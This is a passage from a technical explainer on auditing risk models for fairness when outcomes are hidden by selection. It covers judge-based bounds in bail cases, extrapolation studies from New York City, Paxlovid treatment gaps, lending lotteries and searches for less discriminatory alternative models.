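Some courts provide better evidence about the unseen cases than a substitute outcome can. When a court assigns cases to judges at random, every judge faces the same mix of defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others do. A lenient judge's records therefore contain outcomes for the kinds of people a strict judge would keep in jail.

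The judge is then an instrument, something that affects who is selected but is unrelated to the true outcome. Rambachan and colleagues mention other instruments, including the shift during which a patient arrives at a hospital and the dates on which American states changed their banking rules.

### Bounds from each judge

Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants, and 18% of all the defendants assigned to this judge are released and then offend. (In bail research, offending usually means missing a court date or being arrested again before trial.) If none of the 10% who stay in jail would have offended, the offending rate is 18%, and if all of them would have, it is 28%. Because the judge's cases are a random sample, the range [0.18, 0.28] applies to the whole population of defendants.

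A second judge releases 60%, and 9% of those assigned are released and offend. The same arithmetic gives [0.09, 0.49]. In general, if Z is the judge and Y is the recorded outcome, which is 0 for anyone in jail,

P(Y = 1 | Z = z) ≤ P(Y* = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | Z = z) + P(D = 0 | Z = z).

The true rate must lie within every judge's range, so it lies in the intersection of those ranges, here [0.18, 0.28]. These bounds originate in work Manski published in 1994.

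If the two judges have equal caseloads, 75% of all defendants were released and 13.5% were released and offended. An auditor who ignores who decided each case gets a worst-case range of [0.135, 0.385], which is two and a half times as wide as the intersection of the two judges' ranges. The intersection also implies that the quarter who stayed in jail would have offended at a rate between 18% and 58%. Released defendants offended at a rate of 18%, so the jailed defendants' rate is between 1 and about 3.2 times as high. Without an instrument, the auditor had to choose these limits, L and Γ, by judgment. Rambachan and colleagues convert the bounds into limits on the confounding function in the same way, separately for each set of recorded characteristics.

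The width of each judge's range equals the share of defendants that judge detains. The most lenient judge therefore has the narrowest range, and the intersection can be no wider than that. It can be narrower if judges disagree about whom to release. Suppose a third judge releases 85% of assigned defendants, and 20% of assigned defendants are released and offend. This judge's range is [0.20, 0.35], which shrinks the intersection to [0.20, 0.28]. The third judge released a smaller share of defendants than the first, but a larger share were released and offended, so the two must disagree about whom to release.

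If all judges ranked defendants in the same order and differed only in how many they released, a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge released. The strict judge's range would then always contain the lenient judge's range, so it would not narrow the bounds. Many other methods that use judges as instruments need this assumption, called monotonicity, but the bounds do not because each range uses only one judge's decisions. This is an advantage because Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tested monotonicity on New York City's bail judges and decisively rejected it for both white and Black defendants.

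The ranges can also show that an assumption is false. Suppose a fourth judge released 95% of the defendants assigned to them, and 30% of all those assigned were released and offended. The range would be [0.30, 0.35], which does not overlap with [0.18, 0.28]. If the caseloads were large enough to rule out chance, the auditor would know that assignment was not random or that judges affected offending in some other way. Overlapping ranges do not prove that the assumptions hold.

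### From one rate to a gap between groups

The auditor bounds a group's true positive rate by applying the same arithmetic separately to the defendants the model flags and those it does not. In an invented court, one judge releases 90% of group A, but no judge releases more than 60% of group B. The table gives the records of the most lenient judge for each group, per 1,000 defendants assigned.

| Group | Model's verdict | Assigned | Released | Released and offended | Would offend if released |
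|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flagged | 300 | 240 | 110 | 110 to 170 |
| A | Not flagged | 700 | 660 | 70 | 70 to 110 |
| B | Flagged | 450 | 150 | 45 | 45 to 345 |
| B | Not flagged | 550 | 450 | 45 | 45 to 145 |

Group A's true positive rate lies between 110/(110 + 110) = 0.500 and 170/(170 + 70) = 0.708. Group B's lies between 0.237 and 0.885, so the gap, A minus B, is between −0.385 and 0.471. The false positive rate is between 0.171 and 0.244 in group A and between 0.172 and 0.500 in group B, so the gap is between −0.329 and 0.071.

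Group B accounts for most of the width of the bounds on both gaps. Suppose the court appoints a new judge who releases 380 of group B's flagged defendants, of whom 130 offend, and 520 of its unflagged defendants, of whom 50 offend. Group B's true positive rate would then be between 0.619 and 0.800, and the gap in true positive rates would be between −0.300 and 0.089, a range less than half as wide as before. A court can have many judges who are lenient overall but none who are lenient toward a particular group, so an auditor should check judges' release rates separately for each group.

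More detailed records can narrow the bounds obtained from random assignment, although they could not narrow the worst-case bounds. One judge may be the most lenient in drug cases and another with older defendants. The auditor can intersect the judges' ranges within each type of case and add up the results.

### Why sampling error makes the intersection too narrow

With real records, the auditor has only an estimate of each judge's range. The lower end of the intersection is the highest of the judges' lower ends, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. For the same reason, the upper end is usually too low.

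The error can be large. Suppose 50 judges decide 400 cases each and all have the same true range, [0.18, 0.28]. On average, the highest estimated lower end would be about 0.223 and the lowest estimated upper end about 0.230, so the estimated range would be less than 1 point wide instead of 10. In many samples the lower end would exceed the upper end, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the assignment was not random. Splitting the cases by recorded characteristics makes this worse, because each judge then has fewer cases of each type.

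Rambachan and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. An auditor can use the bounds from a single judge, ideally one chosen before looking at the outcomes, or replace the maximum and minimum with smooth functions that stay close to them. Smoothing is useful when the inputs are estimated with machine learning, because the standard corrections for errors in those inputs do not work at the sharp corners of a maximum.

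### Contraction

In their 2017 paper on selective labels, Lakkaraju and co-authors proposed contraction, a method that compares a risk model with human judges and returns one number, the model's failure rate. The auditor starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and removes those with the highest risk scores until the share remaining matches a stricter judge's release rate. The failure rate is the number of offenders who remain divided by the number of defendants assigned to the lenient judge.

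The lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them offended. To match the strict judge's release rate of 60%, the auditor removes the 300 released defendants with the highest scores. If 100 of those offended, 80 offenders remain, and the failure rate is 8% of all 1,000 defendants. The strict judge's failure rate was 9%, so the model looks slightly safer.

This is correct only if the model would also have detained the 100 people whom the lenient judge kept in jail, or if those it would have released are as risky as the people who take their place in the calculation. Suppose the model would have released 30 of them. Its 600 releases would be those 30 plus 570 people with known outcomes. If 70 of the 570 offended, the model's failure rate could be anywhere from 7% to 10%, and it might be worse than the strict judge. Rambachan and colleagues describe the result of contraction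 as a single point in the identified set, like the 8% here.

Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) built on this technique in a study of bail in New York City, and concluded that a predictive model could be more accurate than judges and also reduce racial disparities. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) report in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that later researchers have turned contraction into a formal instrumental variable method. Contraction has another drawback for comparing groups, which is that the failure rate depends on how common offending is in each group as well as on the model. The failure rate also leaves out the offenders whom the model would detain, so it does not give a true positive rate.

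### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant, the offending rate among that judge's defendants would be the population rate. No judge does this, so Arnold and colleagues estimate the rate by fitting a line or curve to actual judges' release and offending rates and extending it to a release rate of 100%.

In the two-judge example, 15% of the defendants released by the strict judge offended (9 of 60), as did 20% of those released by the lenient judge (18 of 90). A straight line through these points reaches 21.7% at a release rate of 100%, which implies that about 37% of the defendants the lenient judge detained would offend if released. A curve through the same points could instead turn down to 18% or rise sharply to 28%. All of these curves fit the records, so choosing one requires an assumption.

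The method can work even if judges rank defendants differently. Arnold and colleagues give a simple model where judges differ in how well they identify risky defendants. The relationship is a straight line if average skill is the same at every level of leniency, and quadratic if skill changes steadily with leniency. They also use local linear regression, which gives most weight to the judges nearest to full release. In each case, the curve must keep its shape beyond the most lenient judge.

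### Bail decisions in New York City

Arnold and colleagues started with all 1,458,056 arraignments in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped some cases, including those that ended at the arraignment, which left 595,186 cases and 268 judges. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among those released, 26.6% of white defendants and 33.2% of Black defendants missed a court date or were arrested again.

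Discrimination here means a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, a definition based on the legal doctrine of disparate impact. One such difference is among defendants who would offend, and another is among those who would not. The overall disparity is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is.

To compute it, the researchers need only one missing number per group, the true offending rate. The records show how many of the people each judge released did and did not offend. The offending rate gives the total number of people in each of these two categories, which the researchers use as the denominators.

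The table shows the results for four extrapolations. The last one comes from an explicit model of how judges weigh noisy signals of risk.

| Extrapolation | Offending rate, white | Offending rate, Black | Disparity in release rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |
| Model of judges | 39.1% | 44.1% | 4.7 points |

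The disparity was 6.8 points after adjusting for the court and time of each hearing. Comparing people with the same potential to offend leaves 62% of that disparity under the local linear estimate and 79% under the linear and quadratic estimates. Arnold and colleagues estimate that at least 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same potential.

The result depends more on how the researchers define the groups than on which curve they choose. Their main analysis counts Hispanic white defendants as white. When they instead compared non-Hispanic white defendants with everyone else in the sample, the local linear estimate rose from 4.2 to 11.2 points.

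### Risk models in New York City

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to a risk model in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, a 2020 working paper published in 2021. They used the same 595,186 cases and trained a machine learning model on released defendants, without using race. They set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate.

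A model needs two missing numbers per group, because it would release some people whom judges detained. One is the offending rate, μ. The other is ρ, the share of the group who would offend and whom the model would release. If t is the share of the group whom the model would release, which is known, and being flagged means a recommendation to detain, then

true positive rate = 1 − ρ/μ and false positive rate = 1 − (t − ρ)/(1 − μ).

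To estimate ρ, the researchers take the defendants each judge released and calculate the share who offended and whom the model would also release. They then extrapolate this share to a release rate of 100%.

The model recommended release an estimated 7.9 to 8.6 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential to offend. The local linear estimate, 7.9 points, is 76% of the raw disparity of 10.4 points. A simpler regression model, based on a risk tool that several American courts use, had a disparity of 6.7 points.

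Their estimates also imply the gaps in true and false positive rates shown below, white minus Black.

| Extrapolation | Disparity in recommended release | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8.6 points | −11 points | −7 points |
| Quadratic | 8.0 points | −27 points | +2 points |
| Local linear | 7.9 points | −16 points | −3 points |

The overall disparity barely changes with the form of extrapolation, but the gap in true positive rates more than doubles from the linear to the quadratic version, and the gap in false positive rates changes sign. Some of this variation is sampling error, since the quadratic inputs have standard errors of roughly 0.02.

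The overall disparity is stable because errors in ρ almost cancel. The number of people the model would release is fixed. If ρ is too low for Black defendants, the model seems to flag more of those who would offend and fewer of those who would not. This makes one gap look larger and the other smaller, so their weighted average hardly changes. An auditor who cares about the two error rates separately therefore cannot rely on the average being stable.

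Selection had little effect on that average. When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, the disparity was just 1.2 points lower, but they needed an estimate for all defendants to know this.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a 2024 manuscript published in 2025, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull went on to change the model. They used 567,687 cases and 265 judges, and a linear risk score based on 12 characteristics other than race. Here they define discrimination as the average difference in risk scores between Black and white defendants with the same true outcome. An ordinary model trained on released defendants gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher. The gap was 2.4 points with linear extrapolation and 2.7 with quadratic extrapolation.

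A linear score is a weighted sum, so the researchers could trace this difference to its inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential to offend, and these convictions had a positive weight in the model. The remedy is to estimate the difference for each input, subtract it from the input for Black defendants, and refit the model. Any linear model that uses the adjusted inputs has no disparity by this definition if the extrapolated estimates are right.

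The new model's mean squared error was also 12.1% lower than the ordinary model's. The improvement came from correcting for selection. A version that corrected for selection but did not change the inputs had a slightly lower error than the new model, and about the same disparity as the ordinary model. The researchers calculated these errors for all defendants, including those in jail, from the same extrapolated quantities they used to build the model. A mistake in the extrapolation would therefore affect both the model and its test.

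The adjustment worked nearly as well without using the random assignment of judges. When the researchers estimated the input differences from released defendants alone, the remaining disparity was 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the version, and was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for lenders and courts without random assignment, but the result may not hold where selection is stronger than in the city studied, which releases almost three quarters of defendants.

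### Bounds and extrapolation on the same question

Arnold and colleagues also calculated bounds on the disparity in judges' decisions. Using the records of all judges together, they bounded the offending rate between 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and between 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants. A disparity of zero is barely possible within these ranges. If the white rate is 34.6%, the local linear estimate, the Black rate would have to be 51.6% for the disparity to be zero. The difference between the groups' offending rates would then be 17 points, almost twice the largest extrapolated estimate.

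Outcomes from lenient judges' cases rule this out. Outcomes at a release rate of 80% put the disparity between 2 and 9 points, and outcomes at 90% put it between 4 and 7. All four extrapolated estimates fall in the narrower range, with the local linear estimate close to the bottom.

The bounds are more persuasive evidence than the extrapolations that a disparity exists, because they do not depend on the shape of a curve. Extrapolation estimates the disparity's size more precisely, though only slightly so here. The gain in precision would be larger in a court whose most lenient judge released 60% of defendants, but the curve would then have to extend across 40 percentage points with no data.

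Arnold and colleagues partially checked the curves by predicting each defendant's offending from recorded characteristics, which gave them a figure for everyone, including those in jail. They then extrapolated as before, using only the figures for released defendants. The 95% confidence interval from the local linear version included the actual average figure for all Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for all white defendants. This supports the method, but the test covers only the part of risk that recorded characteristics can predict.

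Arnold and colleagues did not publish bounds for the risk models. Because the extrapolated error rates varied much more than their average did, bounds on the gaps in true and false positive rates would probably be much wider than bounds on the overall disparity.

### What can go wrong

Random assignment has to hold within each group. Suppose clerks send group B's most serious cases to strict judges. Lenient judges would then see an unusually safe part of group B, and the bounds for that group would be too low even if the judges' caseloads looked balanced overall.

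New York assigns judges to shifts on a rotating calendar, so assignment is close to random only among defendants who reach the same court at about the same time. Arnold and colleagues checked whether recorded characteristics predicted the leniency of a defendant's judge. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants, so the support for random assignment is weaker for Black defendants. The test cannot detect differences in characteristics the court did not record.

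Because courts and shifts differ, the researchers also had to adjust each judge's release and offending rates. Some judges whose adjusted release rate is over 90% may have released a smaller share of defendants but worked in courts where defendants were riskier. The adjustment assumes that the court and time of a hearing shift every judge's rates by the same amount, and the bounds depend on this assumption as much as the extrapolations do. When the researchers relaxed it, the estimated disparity stayed similar, but the standard errors grew so much that the researchers could no longer rule out a disparity of zero.

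The method also requires that judges affect offending only through the decision to release. If lenient judges order more supervision or set bail amounts that give people a reason to return to court, their released defendants will offend less than the same people would under another judge. The ranges for different judges then describe different outcomes, so intersecting them makes no sense. Arnold and colleagues consider this a minor problem in New York, where bail judges make only one decision in a case and earlier studies found that the amount of bail had no separate effect on defendants' behavior. It would be a larger problem for loan officers who also set the interest rate, since a higher rate can itself cause a default.

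Random assignment does not correct errors in the outcomes that the court recorded. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, rearrests overstate how often those defendants offend, and the estimated disparity in release rates is too small. Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

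## Narrowing the bounds with earlier data or newly collected outcomes

Even the most lenient judge keeps some defendants in jail, and many lenders and hospitals have nothing like random assignment. An auditor can instead look for records from before anyone made the decision that hides outcomes, or collect some of the missing outcomes.

### Deaths before the drug existed

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) asked whether patients of different races who needed Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, were equally likely to get it. They counted patients as needing the drug if they would have died without it, which nobody can observe for patients who took it. The treatment rate among patients who would die untreated is a true positive rate, with a doctor's prescription in place of a model's positive prediction.

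Deaths before Paxlovid existed show how often patients with given characteristics die without it. If that risk stayed the same in the later period, the auditor knows both the share of patients whom doctors treated with Paxlovid, p, and the share who would die without it, r. The only unknown is how many patients are in both groups.

The overlap cannot be larger than p or r. It also cannot be smaller than p + r − 1, because the two sets together cannot contain more than 100% of patients. Dividing by r gives

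max(0, (p + r − 1) / r) ≤ treatment rate among those who would die ≤ min(1, p / r).

Suppose doctors treat 50 of 100 patients, and 90 of the 100 would die untreated. At most 10 of the treated patients would have lived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed treatment, or 44% to 56%. If doctors instead treat 40 of the 100 (p = 0.4) and 30 would die untreated (r = 0.3), the range is 0% to 100%, because the treated patients could include all 30 who needed treatment or none of them.

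Recorded characteristics can narrow even this range. The invented patients below have the same overall shares, 40% treated and 30% at risk.

| Patients | Number | Treated | Would die untreated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 90 | 60 | 50 to 60 |
| Younger, uninsured | 100 | 5 | 25 | 0 to 5 |
| Younger, insured | 100 | 25 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 90 | 50 to 70 |

Among older patients, the treatment rate for those who would die without the drug is at least 50/60 = 0.83. Among all patients, the rate is between 50/90 = 0.56 and 70/90 = 0.78. In the pooled calculation, all 120 treated patients could have lived without the drug. The table rules this out, because 90 older patients got the drug and only 40 older patients would have lived without it. The range is narrowest when doctors treat almost everyone or almost no one with given characteristics, or when almost all or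 almost none of those patients would die without the drug.

Recorded characteristics help here, unlike with the worst-case bounds on accuracy, because the earlier deaths fix the number at risk in every cell.

Earlier data are even more useful for auditing a model that relies only on recorded characteristics. The auditor can run the model on the earlier patients and compare its predictions with what happened, which gives a single value for the performance gap instead of a range. The gap for doctors' decisions remains a range because doctors also act on unrecorded information.

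### Racial gaps in Paxlovid treatment

Byun and colleagues used the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, which pools records from 76 American centers on 18,438,581 patients, 7,149,421 of whom had confirmed COVID-19. They kept outpatients who tested positive, met the official criteria for Paxlovid and took no medicine that conflicts with it. These patients were first diagnosed between December 22, 2021, when regulators authorized the drug, and May 31, 2023. The researchers dropped sites with treatment rates below 10%, which may not have recorded every prescription.

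Few outpatients with COVID-19 die, which makes the bounds above almost useless. If r is 1%, the lower bound stays at zero unless doctors treat more than 99% of patients. The researchers therefore added a sensitivity model. Among patients with the same characteristics, the chance of treatment for those who would live can differ from the chance for those who would die by at most a factor γ. The treatment rate among those who would die then lies between

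p / (r + γ(1 − r)) and p / (r + (1 − r)/γ).

When r is small, this is roughly p/γ to p × γ.

Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to get the drug than their White and Asian counterparts. The ranges for Black and White patients do not overlap for any γ up to 1.12, nor do those for Black and Asian patients for any γ up to 1.2. When the outcome is rare, two ranges can be separate only if the underlying rates differ by a factor of more than γ², so the White rate must be at least about 1.25 times the Black rate, and the Asian rate at least about 1.44 times. A γ of 1.12 could close the gap between Black and White patients only if hidden information made the Black patients in most danger more likely to get the drug and the White patients in most danger less likely to get it.

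As a benchmark, the researchers treated diabetes as if it were hidden. Changing a patient's diabetes status changed the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. Because diabetes predicts death only imperfectly, a hidden factor like it would require a γ even closer to 1, and so could not explain the gap. But a doctor who can hear that a patient is short of breath may have stronger information than a diabetes diagnosis, and its effect would need to be only slightly larger to exceed 1.12.

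The main threat to the study is that untreated risk may have changed between the periods. Byun and colleagues expect risk to be stable when its biological causes are stable, but stability is hard to assume for COVID-19. The milder Omicron variant spread through the United States in the same weeks that Paxlovid arrived, and many people had gained immunity from vaccines or earlier infections. If the risk for the older patients in the table had fallen from 60% to 30%, the lower bound on their treatment rate would be 20/30 = 0.67 instead of 0.83.

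If the risk of death fell by the same proportion for everyone, the comparison between races would change little, because r hardly affects the limits when deaths are rare. An uneven fall could create a false gap. For example, suppose vaccines mainly protected older White patients, and doctors prescribe Paxlovid most often to older people. Using the earlier deaths would then give older patients too much weight in the White treatment rate, making it look too high.

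The researchers also assume that, within each racial group, the people who would die have the same mix of characteristics in both periods. If that is true and risk is stable, the group's patients as a whole must also have the same mix in both periods. The auditor can partly test these assumptions by checking the records for this.

### Lending by lottery

Lenders and courts are unlikely to have had a period when they approved or released everyone, so their auditors may need to collect outcomes instead. Collecting outcomes that already exist can be fairly cheap. For example, *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) describes telephoning a subsample of patients whose outcomes are missing from their health records, or reading their charts. But a lender has to make a loan to learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid it.

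In a lottery, the lender approves a random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Because the lender chooses them at random, their default rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate for all such applicants. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals differed slightly because the lender didn't use its scorecard for those customers. They made up about 3% of the applications in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), which uses data from the same lender under its former name, Kreditech.

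The lender lost money on those loans, and the borrowers were left with debts they could not pay. At the default rates reported earlier, 66% for these loans and 39% for ordinary ones, about 530 more borrowers fell at least three months behind than would have with the same number of ordinary loans. Such data are scarce because collecting them causes these losses. Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one earlier series of studies with similar data, published by Banasik, Crook and co-authors between 2003 and 2007.

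### What 100 outcomes would tell the invented lender

In group B, the model is known to be correct for 400 of 1,000 applicants and 500 outcomes are missing, so its accuracy lies in [0.400, 0.900]. Suppose the lender obtains 100 of the missing outcomes. Each one either confirms the model's prediction, which raises the lower bound by 0.001, or contradicts it, which reduces the upper bound by 0.001. The width of the range therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.40, whichever applicants the lender picks. If the model is correct for 48 of the 100, the new range is [0.448, 0.848], and the range for the accuracy gap, A minus B, narrows from [−0.244, 0.456] to [−0.192, 0.408].

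The same 100 outcomes are far more informative if a lottery selects the applicants. The auditor can then estimate that the model is right for 48% of all 500 unfunded applicants, which puts its accuracy in group B at (400 + 240)/1,000 = 0.64. With a sample of 100, the 95% margin of error on that accuracy is about ±0.05. Allowing for this error, the gap between the groups lies between about −0.03 and 0.27, and most of the remaining width comes from group A's 200 unseen outcomes.

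This works only if the lender learns the outcome for everyone it samples. Some of group B's applicants went to cheaper rivals and would turn down a loan. Suppose 40 of the 100 sampled applicants decline, and the model is right about 29 of the other 60. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) proposes using worst-case bounds in such cases. Depending on the 40 missing outcomes, the model could be right about 29% to 69% of the unfunded applicants, so its accuracy in group B is between 0.545 and 0.745, before sampling error. The width, 0.20, is the unseen share of the group times the share of the sample who declined.

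### How many outcomes an audit needs

In *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who can override a lender's refusals. Looking at a refused applicant's file has a small fixed cost. If the auditor also wants to see the outcome, the lender makes the loan, which adds a further cost only if the borrower defaults. The auditor must decide whether the gap in error rates between groups is within a tolerance or exceeds it by more than a margin ε.

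One of the rates is the share of a group's creditworthy people whom the lender approves. It equals the share of the group that got a loan and repaid it, divided by the share that would repay if everyone got a loan. The numerator is already in the lender's records. To estimate the denominator, the auditor goes through applicants from one group at a time, pays to learn the outcomes of those the lender refused, and stops after finding a set number of people who repay. The auditor does the same for people who default.

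Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of outcomes the auditor has to buy is proportional to

(share of the group refused) / (share of the group with that outcome × ε²),

added up over both outcomes and all groups. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number. A rare outcome also raises it, because the auditor has to search longer. Das and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general without further assumptions about the data.

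The formula is more useful for seeing how costs grow than for setting a budget. With two groups, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the algorithm's guarantee requires about 330,000 people with each outcome in each group. Approved borrowers count toward that total at no extra cost to the lender, but few lenders could reach it. In the experiments, the researchers used stopping numbers of 5 to 1,000.

They tested the method by comparing men with women in census records of 48,842 people, with high income as the outcome, and in records of 20,798 law students, with passing the bar exam as the outcome. Both datasets include everyone's outcome, so they trained classifiers and hid the outcomes of people the classifiers rejected. The algorithm cost about half as much as a simpler method that also bought outcomes for people outside the group it was measuring.

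A second algorithm cut the cost much further by assuming that the characteristics of people with each outcome follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve. The auditor estimates these distributions from approved people and uses them with people's recorded characteristics to guess most of the missing outcomes. The number of outcomes the auditor must buy no longer grows as ε shrinks. The algorithm worked on the census data, which the researchers had not altered to fit this assumption. But the auditor must know exactly how recorded characteristics determined approval. If loan officers overrule the classifier for reasons missing from the file, the distributions estimated from approved people may be wrong.

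### Which outcomes to collect first

Some missing outcomes matter more than others. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, ranks them by how much ambiguity each would remove per unit of cost. The method begins with a limit Γ on how far the odds of default among unseen cases can differ from the odds among similar seen cases. The value of an outcome is then

(width of the allowed range for its probability) × (difference the outcome makes to the model's loss) / (cost of collecting it).

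For a fixed model and a fixed definition of a large loss, collecting first the outcomes that would narrow the bounds most reaches any target width with the fewest new outcomes. Collecting a person's outcome doesn't narrow the bounds if the model's loss would be the same whatever that outcome was.

Mansouri applies the rule to a model's average loss on its worst-predicted cases, such as the worst 5%, but the rule also works for simpler measures. The table shows the rule applied to group B's unfunded applicants, with Γ = 2 and equal costs.

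| Model's verdict | Default rate, funded | Allowed rate, unfunded | Value for accuracy | Value for mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25% | 14% to 40% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Not flagged | 6.25% | 3% to 12% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Without a limit on the default rates, each applicant's outcome narrowed the accuracy bounds by the same amount. With the limit, a flagged applicant's outcome narrows them three times as much as an unflagged applicant's, because it is more uncertain. But if defaults are the main cost, the lender should start with the unflagged applicants for both measures, because at the funded default rates a loan to a flagged applicant would cost four times as much on average.

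Mansouri tested the ranking on 53,367 LendingClub loans with known repayment outcomes. Each of 20 simulated trials hid about 55% of the outcomes, with defaults more likely to be hidden than repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about the worst 5% of losses, while random selection removed 16%. Choosing the applicants whose outcomes the model was least sure about removed almost none, because the squared error for a score near one half is nearly the same whether the applicant repays or defaults.

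This comparison understates the value of random selection because it counts what the auditor learns about the people selected, but not what the auditor can infer about everyone else from a random sample. For the invented lender, that inference narrowed the range from 0.40 wide to about 0.10. Mansouri acknowledges that a randomized audit can establish more. An auditor can get some of both advantages by selecting people at random, with higher, known odds for those whose outcomes are most valuable to learn, and adjusting for those odds afterward.

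Mansouri's method is for recovering outcomes that already exist, such as a patient's later treatment at another hospital. If an auditor uses it to choose new loans, the size and terms of those loans must also match what the audit assumes.

### Old records or new outcomes

Reusing earlier records costs little and exposes nobody to new harm. This matters most in medicine, where doctors could not justify withholding a proven drug from random patients to learn who would die without it. Granting loans to applicants at random is easier to defend, since they asked for the loans and many will repay. Releasing defendants at random is much harder to defend, because the people they might harm have not agreed to take part.

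A lender can reduce the harm by limiting the lottery to safer applicants, but it will then learn nothing new about the others. If the invented lender refuses to fund any flagged applicants in group B, funding all 150 unflagged ones would only reduce the width of the accuracy range from 0.50 to 0.35.

Adding more records from before the decision was introduced will not show whether risk has changed since. A lottery measures current risk, and its sampling error shrinks as the lender spends more on it. But loans can take years to default, and by then the applicants may have changed too.

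A small lottery can also test whether old records still apply. Suppose a lender's records from a period when it lent more freely suggest that 30% of flagged applicants would default. If the lender now funds 100 flagged applicants at random and 45 default, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the auditor should stop relying on the old rate.

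## Asking whether a fairer model exists when outcomes are missing

Besides measuring a model's performance gap, a regulator or court may ask whether the lender could have used another model that works about as well with less disparity, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Under the traditional US approach to disparate impact, this question comes last, after the lender has shown that its model serves a legitimate purpose. In employment cases, the person alleging discrimination has to prove that an alternative exists. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, point out that most claimants lack the data, computing power and expertise to train one. Missing outcomes make the proof even harder, because the records do not show how accurate either model is.

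### The set of good models

Coston and colleagues begin with the loss of accuracy that a lender could tolerate. Their "set of good models" contains every model f, within some class such as logistic regressions, that satisfies

loss(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(current model),

where loss is an average prediction error and δ is the tolerance, for example 1%. They then search this set for the smallest and largest disparity. If the current model's disparity is far above the smallest, the lender will struggle to defend it as necessary. The auditor needs to know only the current model's average loss, which helps when a vendor keeps the model itself secret.

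The tolerance has a legal counterpart in how effective an alternative must be. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested "comparably effective". A model chosen for accuracy alone is very unlikely to be among the fairest, and even a small tolerance can allow a much fairer one. In one dataset in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), the fairest of 40 randomly drawn models within 2% of the lowest possible error had 46% less disparity than the most accurate model.

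Coston and colleagues search by repeatedly training models on reweighted data, with a penalty that rises whenever the loss exceeds the limit. The result is a random mixture of at most two models, so two applicants with identical files can get different scores, which a lender may find hard to explain.

They first applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they searched among logistic regressions that used only age and number of prior offenses and had a loss within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows the average score for Black defendants minus the average score for white defendants.

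| Defendants compared | Smallest gap in the set | Largest gap in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any model in the set, which is possible because it uses up to 137 characteristics and need not belong to the class of models searched. The fairer models were no less accurate on new data. The one with the smallest gap across everyone had a loss of 0.095, compared with 0.102 for COMPAS. But no model in the set eliminated the gap among people with the same outcome.

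These results apply only to released defendants. The file contains neither characteristics nor outcomes for people who stayed in jail, and the researchers did not correct for their absence. An auditor could not even compute worst-case bounds from such a file, because it does not show how many people are missing or which of them the model would have flagged.

In their Commonwealth Bank simulation, Coston and colleagues had every applicant's characteristics, so they could impute the missing outcomes. The models they compared had areas under the ROC curve of roughly 0.66 to 0.70, and their average predicted risk was up to about 0.04 higher for disadvantaged regions than for the rest. Using the imputed outcomes, they found models with smaller gaps than the most accurate models and a similar area under the curve to theirs. When they searched using only funded applicants, the gap shrank in the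 training data but grew on new applications.

That simulation excluded hidden differences by design. With real outcomes, such differences could distort both sides of the comparison, so a model that appears to be within 1% of the lender's might be much worse.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liu and colleagues drop the no-hidden-difference assumption for one pair of measures. They measure accuracy by the error rate, or share of wrong verdicts, in each of groups A and B, and fairness by the size of the gap between the two groups' flagging rates. One model improves on another if none of these three numbers is higher and at least one is lower.

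Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, introduced the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models that no other model improves on. A lender's model has a better alternative unless it is on the frontier, where any change that helps one group or narrows the flagging gap makes something else worse.

The frontier can include models that are less accurate for both groups than another model if they flag the groups at more similar rates. Two models on the frontier can therefore have very different disparities, and choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

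The current model's error rates and the position of the frontier both depend on the same missing outcomes, so the auditor knows neither. Checking every possible set of outcomes would be impossible, but Liu and colleagues show that checking one set is enough.

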